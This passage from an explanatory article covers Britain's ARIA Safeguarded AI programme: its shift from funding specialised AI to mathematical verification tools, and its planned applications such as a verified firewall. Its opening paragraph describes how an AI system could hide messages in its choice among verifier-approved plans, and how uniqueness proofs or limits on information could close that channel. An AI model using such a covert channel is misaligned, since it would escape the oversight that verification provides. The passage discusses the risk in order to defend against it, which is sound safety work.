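A verifier that accepts any compliant plan also lets the AI system choose among those plans, and the system could use its choice to pass on hidden messages. If 1,024 plans comply, the choice can carry ten bits. The post proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only give that solution or decline. Where this is too strict, the verifier could limit how much information the choice carries.

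### ARIA's change of direction

Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for its verification work. David Dalrymple stopped selecting the team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary skills would soon appear anyway.

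The programme moved the £18 million reserved for that work into mathematical tools. According to Ammann, who had become programme director by May 2026, these include a common language for models that mix continuous and discrete states, probabilities and ranges of probabilities. Engineers could use it to write an interval model of a power grid, but they would still have to justify the model's ranges. As machines take over more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, and some of the funding is for helping people audit these. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point, that the hard part moves into the model.

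Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 for the first applications, in cybersecurity, was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, provides some evidence that this can work. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But proofs became much more laborious as systems grew, and ARIA hopes that AI can change this.

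The gap between the coarse and the fine description is also easiest to control in software, since engineers design chips to behave digitally. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software but says this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself.

Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, followed by scientific models of the climate, epidemics and the economy. The programme may check the scientific models, where causes are uncertain, for consistency instead of correctness. This is a weaker aim than Level 4 because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world. As of May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but not all of that for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.
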